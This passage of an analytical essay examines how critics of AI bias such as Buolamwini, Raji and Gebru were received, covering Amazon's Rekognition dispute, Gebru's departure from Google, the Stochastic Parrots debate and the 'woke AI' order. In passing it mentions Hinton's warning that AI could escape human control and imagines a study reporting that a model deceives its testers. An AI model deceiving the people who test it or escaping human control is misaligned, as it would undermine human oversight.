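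The best programs now make far fewer mistakes than those of 2019, but police don't always use the best programs or strict settings. In December 2025 the British government published tests of the program that police used to search their national database. At a low threshold, it returned false matches in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9 percent. Police leaders had earlier raised the threshold to reduce the bias, but lowered it after forces complained of losing leads. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. The government said it had bought a replacement without significant bias. In January 2026 it announced plans to expand its fleet of police vans with live facial recognition from 10 to 50.

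### Would Amazon have believed someone else?

The dispute looks like a case of the asymmetry that Collins and Bell describe. Two Black women reported that an Amazon product failed on women who looked like them, and Amazon called their work misleading. But the company had already answered a similar criticism from someone else.

In July 2018, six months before the second audit appeared, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) spent $12.33 using Rekognition to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reported that nearly 40 percent of the 28 were people of color, who made up 20 percent of Congress. If race made no difference, a share that large would occur by chance only one or two times in a hundred.

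According to GeekWire, Wood also said the ACLU should have used a confidence threshold of 99 percent instead of 80, and that Amazon's own test at 99 percent had found no errors. Six months later he made nearly the same objections to Raji and Buolamwini.

The objection about the threshold was stronger against the ACLU, which had tested matching and drawn conclusions about police. But the 80 percent threshold was Amazon's default. The company first said it advised police to use 95 percent, then said 99 percent a day later, and had published instructions in 2017 for searching arrest photographs at 85 percent, according to ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*.

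Amazon therefore seems to have had a standard answer for critics of Rekognition, but its tone varied. Wood joked to the ACLU's readers that nobody should throw away an oven because someone had set the temperature wrong, but he accused Raji and Buolamwini of spreading false conclusions through the news media. The difference could reflect who they were, or that *The New York Times* had just covered their results.

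The other companies offer a second comparison because they were responding to the same lead researcher. In Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019), Ruchir Puri, chief scientist of IBM Research, said he had replied to Buolamwini's email "pretty much right away" and called the relationship "very fruitful". Microsoft declined to comment but cut its error rate on darker women from 20.8 to 1.5 percent. Kairos's founder publicly engaged with the research and said it resonated with him as a member of a minority.

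Different stakes probably explain much of the difference in how the companies responded. IBM and Microsoft were told of the results privately and could respond by improving a product. Amazon's critics, who by 2019 included its own employees and some of its investors, wanted it to give up customers. But IBM had also supplied police, so selling to police doesn't explain everything.

None of this rules out prejudice at Amazon, since a company with a commercial reason to reject a criticism may reject it more easily when it comes from some people. It also does not show how readers judged the two sides. Buolamwini had founded an advocacy group, the Algorithmic Justice League, and told Congress that she spoke both as a researcher and as someone who had experienced the bias herself. In the experiments on me-search, readers often inferred a personal stake from less information than this. But Wood's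 post mentioned neither her race nor her activism, and Amazon's stake was much easier to see.

Many people did believe her. By May 2019, media in more than 40 countries had covered her research, and Congress had invited her to testify. She may have persuaded people partly because she offered portraits, a dermatologist's ratings and error rates that rivals could recompute, much as Ida B. Wells argued from the *Chicago Tribune*'s lists of lynchings. Her success doesn't show that people would have believed a Black woman who had only the story about the mask.

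### Who got the credit on television

In May 2021 the CBS program *60 Minutes* ran a 13-minute feature on racial bias in police facial recognition. Its expert was Patrick Grother, the white man who led NIST's tests. The presenter, Anderson Cooper, praised the "landmark study" by Grother's team. Buolamwini, who said she had helped with the feature, did not appear in it. Tawana Petty, a Black organizer against facial recognition in Detroit who had also advised the program, did not appear either. The only Black people who spoke were men whom police had wrongly arrested.

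The anthropologist Nina Dewi Toft Djanegara took up the complaint in *Why are women of color erased from their own science stories?*, published in The Objective. She pointed out that Grother's own report listed Buolamwini's work among its motivations. She also gave innocent reasons why journalists drop people they have interviewed, such as deadlines and changes in a story's direction.

Another innocent reason for choosing Grother is that the program was about police matching faces, which he had measured and Buolamwini had not. A producer who took Amazon's distinction seriously would have picked him too. But this explains only the choice of the main expert. Cooper could have mentioned the earlier audits in a sentence, and the distinction is no reason to leave out Petty, who had campaigned against police use of the technology itself.

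Djanegara overstates Buolamwini's role by suggesting that researchers might never have noticed the bias without her. *Gender Shades* itself cites a 2012 study in which face recognition programs did worse on women, Black people and young adults. Buolamwini and Gebru's contribution was to measure accuracy by skin type and gender together and to name the companies whose software they tested.

CBS had covered Buolamwini's research before, so its journalists were not simply unwilling to credit her. One program can't show whether journalists generally prefer the government's white expert. Someone could find out by taking a large sample of news reports on bias in facial recognition and counting how many name Grother and how many name Buolamwini, Gebru or Raji, with separate counts for reports about matching and about gender labels.

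## The dispute over the harms of large language models

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who had co-written the first audit of facial analysis software, was leading Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. That autumn the two of them, three other Google researchers and two University of Washington linguists wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Google told its employees to withdraw the paper or take their names off it. By early December Gebru had lost her job, and people still disagree about whether Google objected to the paper, its subject or her.

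### What the paper claimed

A language model learns to predict missing words by adjusting internal numbers, called parameters, as it processes a huge number of passages. Companies had been improving these models largely by making them bigger. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters in 2019, and its Switch-C had 1.57 trillion by early 2021. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether such models could be too big.

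"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discussed environmental harm. It cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. It added that the people harmed by climate change are often not the ones who benefit from the models. One example was the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, though nobody was building models of this size for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

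Their next concern was the training text. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users linked to, and 67 percent of American Reddit users were men. For GPT-3, it chose web pages like these. The makers of another large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which excluded pornography but also pages where gay men use words like "twink" about themselves. Bender and colleagues concluded that a bigger dataset is not necessarily more diverse, and that developers should collect only as much text as they can document.

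"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" called a language model a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance) that strings words together according to how often they have occurred together, "without any reference to meaning". The paper argued that readers supply the meaning themselves and may wrongly assume that someone meant something by the words. It gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them".

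### How Gebru left Google

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff, published in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He said the team had shared the paper one day before the deadline, though Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He also said the paper "ignored too much relevant research" on making models more efficient and less biased.

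The point about efficiency had merit. In April 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, reported that the 284-tonne estimate was about 88 times too high. Google had an interest in a lower figure, but it had run the search and knew what hardware it had used. The same researchers estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, so the concern about growing models remained reasonable.

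Reviewers who think a paper ignores relevant research normally ask for it to be added. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she asked what to change and sent managers a six-page reply, and was then asked to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names. By her account, her manager was allowed to read her the objections from a confidential document but not to tell her who had written them. Her team had already sent the draft to more than 30 researchers, including some they expected to disagree. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote on Twitter that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive information but never for the quality of the literature review.

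Both sides agree that Gebru then set conditions for staying, including learning who had reviewed the paper. Dean said she had offered her resignation and Google accepted it. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her vacation, according to MIT Technology Review (2020), and that Google fired her. She had also emailed an internal women's group, urging members to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for acting on them. Google ended her employment at once and gave that email as a reason, calling her behavior "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", as Columbia Journalism Review reported. I think "fired" is more accurate, because an employee who offers to discuss a leaving date hasn't left yet.

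### The Playbook and a rival explanation

Three researchers at MIT saw an old pattern in these events. Turner, Wood and D'Ignazio, in *The Abuse and Misogynoir Playbook*, use the scholar Moya Bailey's word "misogynoir" for the particular mix of racism and sexism that Black women face. VentureBeat summarizes their pattern in five steps:

1. **Contribution:** a Black woman publishes something that upsets the status quo.
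2. **Disbelief:** people say that it can't be true or that she can't have done it.
3. **Dismissal:** they discredit her or try to make her doubt herself.
4. **Erasure:** they shut her out and stop mentioning her work.
5. **Revisionism:** they tell a version of events that leaves it out.

Turner and two coauthors described the demand to retract the paper as disbelief, Dean's email as dismissal, and Google's reorganization of its ethics teams in February 2021 as erasure and revisionism. They also applied the pattern to Phillis Wheatley, the enslaved poet whose authorship people doubted in the 1700s, and to Ida B. Wells.

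The Playbook is an interpretation of cases chosen because they fit. To test it, someone would have to decide in advance what would not count as a step, collect unwelcome findings by Black women and by other researchers, and count how often each step followed. Google put Marian Croak, a Black vice president, in charge of the reorganized teams, according to Grant and Bass (2021). Turner thought the reorganization helped the public believe that the matter was settled, and Wood observed that Black women can take part in misogynoir too. Both may be right, but if the Playbook fits whether Google promotes a Black woman or ignores Black women altogether, Croak's appointment is not evidence for it.

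The erasure was at most partial. In January 2024 the American Dialect Society made "stochastic parrot" its AI-related word of the year for 2023.

The main rival explanation is that Google was protecting a product. If so, it should have treated other inconvenient researchers similarly, and there is some evidence that it did. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review for papers on sensitive topics and, for at least three papers, had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, who is white, saying she had taken confidential documents, according to The National (2021). In 2022 it fired Satrajit Chatterjee, a man whose team had disputed a celebrated Google paper on chip design. Google said it had cause to fire him and that his team's rebuttal did not meet its standards for publication.

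These cases show that researchers who were not Black women also lost jobs at Google after such disputes, but not that Google was equally quick to act against everyone. Gebru gave one comparison that suggests it wasn't. When she sought to become a manager, people raised the concern that she might not know managers could be fired. She asked others who had become managers at her level, and by her account nobody had raised this with them. Google could have checked such claims against its records. It ended an inquiry into her departure in February 2021, apologized for how it had handled the exit and changed some policies, but declined to reveal its findings, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021).

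### Was size the problem?

The most useful technical criticism from outside Google came from Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language. His *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) endorsed most of the paper but objected to its focus on model size. He argued that a small model trained on racist text will repeat it too, and that the number of parameters is a poor guide to energy use. Switch-C, the largest model on the paper's list, was also one of the more efficient. He feared that readers would conclude small models were safe.

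Goldberg went too far in saying that none of the concerns was about size. Bender and colleagues had cited evidence that larger models more readily leak personal information from their training data. Documentation also gets harder as a dataset grows, because nobody can read a trillion words. Gebru answered that she and her co-authors had meant the size of the data as well as the model.

Small datasets can leave out minorities entirely. A commenter on Goldberg's post pointed to a German credit dataset with only 1,000 entries. The Sorbs, a Slavic minority, number about 60,000 in a country of more than 80 million, so a random sample of that size would on average include fewer than one Sorb. The commenter added that when researchers choose the texts by hand, the dataset can reflect their own prejudices instead of those found on the internet.

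### Was the paper political?

Other objections concerned the authors' politics. The philosopher of science Michael Lissack called the paper "advocacy disguised as research". In *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), he praised its questions but listed twelve assumptions he thought the authors had hidden. One was that an action is fair only if it also benefits the worst-off, and another was that some experts are wise enough to choose a model's training text. He also complained that they counted harms without weighing benefits, and compared this to the fraud of Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who invented data.

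The comparison is unfair, because Stapel's readers could not see that his data were fake, while anyone can see which side Bender and colleagues took. Lissack was working from a draft, and in the published version Bender and colleagues briefly discuss benefits such as automatic captions for deaf people. Lissack wrote on Twitter that Google was clearing out "its woke activists so that the scientists can go back to work", according to The Daily Dot. This assumes that a person can't be both an activist and a scientist, which confuses having a side with failing to follow the evidence.

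Goldberg made a more careful version of the charge. He said the authors assumed that a model should reflect the world as they thought it should be, when it could also reflect language as people use it. A program that has never seen a slur can't recognize one, and historians may want a model that keeps the prejudices of its sources. He called the authors' beliefs "north-american and left-leaning".

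Some commenters replied that internet text isn't a neutral record of how people speak, because it overrepresents whoever posts most. One noted that GPT-3 associated Muslims with terrorism, although the great majority of the world's two billion Muslims are not violent. Goldberg answered that he had meant only that a model of Reddit should reflect Reddit, and that developers could often prevent harm in the finished product instead of in the model.

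Another commenter pointed out that researchers who assume bigger models are better never have to present this as a viewpoint. In support of this, Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022) examined 100 highly cited machine learning papers and found that about 1 percent discussed possible harms. By Lissack's standard, nearly all of those papers were one-sided too, but few people called them advocacy.

Bender and colleagues had also partly answered the charge in advance. They wrote that any technical definition of inappropriate speech is "necessarily political", including one that keeps things as they are. Gebru went further in her interview. Much like Haraway, she rejected the "view from nowhere" that science students learn and advised researchers to use their lived experience. Such statements make it easy to hear her as partisan, but a reader who disagrees with them can still check how many Reddit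 users are men.

### What has held up by 2026

The claim in the paper's title has held up worst. Bender and colleagues wrote that language models understood nothing and that high scores on tests of understanding might be leading researchers "down the garden path". Companies kept building larger models, which now write working software and prove new mathematical theorems.

In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, the blogger SE Gyges traces the mistake to a definition by Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller, who described meaning as a link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate about something outside language. By that definition, a program trained only on text can't learn meaning, however well it performs. But Bender and Koller had allowed that tests attached to computer code would provide part of the link. Developers now train models on images and reward them for code that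 passes tests, so by that standard the models have some access to meaning. The definition still raises the question of who is responsible for a chatbot's statements if nobody intended them, but it can't be used to judge what a chatbot can do.

Bender and colleagues also doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain models often enough to keep up with social change. Companies now release new models several times a year.

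Their concerns about bias have held up better. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models the same content in African American English and in standard American English. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English and were more likely to sentence them to death in hypothetical trials. Training on human feedback had taught the models to say nicer things about Black people openly but had not removed this hidden prejudice. Dean was right that methods for reducing bias existed, but they did not solve the problem.

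The evidence on energy supports both sides. Google reported in 2025 that the energy used by a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot had fallen 33-fold in a year. But the International Energy Agency expects data centers to use more than twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024. Bender and colleagues had warned that running a model might use far more energy than training it.

### Hinton's ranking of the risks

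In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google to warn that AI could escape human control. When CNN's Jake Tapper asked about Gebru's firing, Hinton said that her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the danger of machines taking over. *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (Rolling Stone India, 2023) reports that he later told the magazine that people need to confront bias urgently but that being replaced by a more intelligent machine is the greater threat. He also said he had kept quiet about Gebru's departure because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it.

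According to the article, harm to real people is existential for those people, while the danger Hinton warns of is hypothetical. But much of what Gebru and her co-authors warned of in 2020 had also not happened yet. They were right to raise it early, and by the same reasoning others can legitimately warn about a loss of control.

Rumman Chowdhury, who had led an ethics team at Twitter, offered a different answer. She said that people who fear an AI catastrophe tend to be rich, white or male enough to escape structural inequality, so they think of other dangers. This may help explain which risks occur to people first, as Harding would expect, but it isn't evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. She is also judging a claim by who makes it, as listeners do when they attribute Gebru's findings to her race.

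Hinton didn't question Gebru's evidence or motives, so his remark isn't clearly a case of giving her too little credibility. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone will rank that risk above discrimination, while someone who thinks the chance is one in a million may not. They could disagree in this way no matter who gave the warning.

It is harder to explain why the public received Hinton and Gebru differently. Hinton's warning made the front page of *The New York Times*. He had a longer career and a more famous prize, and he seemed to be speaking against his own interest, since he had helped to invent the technology. Seniority is a partly fair reason to listen to someone. But Gebru said she was the first Black woman research scientist at Google, so people who judge by seniority will rarely hear from a Black woman.

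Men who warn of an AI catastrophe are called partisan too. In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen listed both "tech ethics" and "existential risk" among the enemies of technological progress. Critics often accuse these men of belonging to a cult or of wanting regulation to burden smaller competitors, while Gebru's critics more often pointed to identity politics. So listeners may suspect anyone who asks an industry to slow down, and use the speaker's identity to decide which motive to suspect.

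### Ethics work inside companies

Between 2021 and 2023, David Gray Widder interviewed 75 researchers, developers and activists. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) reports that many of them saw ethics work as a chore, separate from the real work of building systems. One example was filling in model cards, short documents invented by Mitchell, Gebru and others that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. A machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, once worked out how to complete the release paperwork, and her colleagues always left it to her after that.

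Some people tried to give ethics work more standing by turning it into numbers. One engineer complained that a model card was "subjective" because a colleague might fill it in differently, so his team was automating it. It is sensible to want an error rate that doesn't depend on who measures it, but the engineer still has to decide which errors matter.

Another person Widder interviewed developed virtual reality software and was the only woman of color on her team. The software showed users white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colors and for controls that people with one hand could use, and cited research showing that inclusive products keep customers. When this argument failed, she described what it was like to see white hands in place of her own. Her colleagues told her that "nobody asked for it", and the team made the hands grey.

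Grey hands treat every user the same, but they don't give anyone what she asked for. When her colleagues said "nobody", they meant paying customers, so they may have been thinking only of sales. But she had asked, and she worried that they would dismiss her requests as quirks of her identity.

Widder's interviews can show that such things happen but not how often. His sample included 57 men, 13 women, four non-binary people and one person who declined to state a gender. He found some of them through referrals, varied his questions, and heard only one side of each dispute. He says his activism against surveillance and policing technology affects his interpretation. He argues that model cards give numbers more authority and so marginalize lived experience as much as they make ethics respectable, but the interviews don't measure this. Buolamwini's error rates are a counterexample, since they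 got her experience with the white mask a hearing in Congress.

### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It described diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and objected to concepts in AI including critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful. The models' developers must also not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

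The case for the order rests partly on real mistakes. In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 got images that included Black and Asian people. Google, which had tuned the model to show a range of people, admitted that it had overdone this and suspended the feature. A government that relies on such a model has good reason to want accurate answers. Goldberg, too, had argued that a model should sometimes show the world as it is rather than as its developers would like it to be.

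The order applies only to models the government buys. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and update their buying procedures by March 2026. Sellers can largely comply by documenting how they built and instructed a model, which is similar to what Bender and colleagues had asked for.

The list of ideologies is harder to defend. Intersectionality can be a political commitment, but it also covers claims that anyone can test, such as the finding that Microsoft's program mislabeled darker-skinned women far more often than the separate effects of sex and skin color predicted. A model that reports this finding is accurate, so if an official treats the word "intersectionality" as a sign of ideology, the demand for neutrality will conflict with the demand for truth. Lissack asked who would be wise enough to choose a model's training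 text, and one could ask the same about officials who decide which ideas are neutral.

### Changing only the author

No well-known experiment has tested whether people believe a claim about the harms of AI less because of its author's race or gender. Kwarteng, Farrell and colleagues studied Twitter reactions to four Black women in tech who had reported misogynoir, and sorted the reactions into types, such as policing the woman's tone. The study didn't include reactions to similar reports from other people, so it can't show whether Black women got a worse response.

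An experiment could give AI researchers a one-page summary of a study under the name and photograph of a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man, all with the same job and publication record. The study would report that a hiring program marks down Black applicants, that a model deceives the people testing it, or that a new method makes models faster. Readers would first estimate how likely such a result was, then rate the evidence, the author's motives and how strongly they themselves believed the finding.

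If readers doubted the Black woman only when she reported the biased hiring program, they would probably be assuming she had a stake in the finding. If they doubted her on all three subjects, the cause would more likely be a general prejudice. If they doubted the hiring study no matter who had written it, the cause would be its subject. They might also distrust every author who reported a deceptive model, which would fit the complaints of the men who warn of catastrophe. The researchers would need about 400 readers for each of the 12 versions, or 4,800 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two authors on one subject.

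Such an experiment would show how readers respond on average, but not why a few managers at Google acted as they did in November 2020. The findings that the company kept private might explain that.
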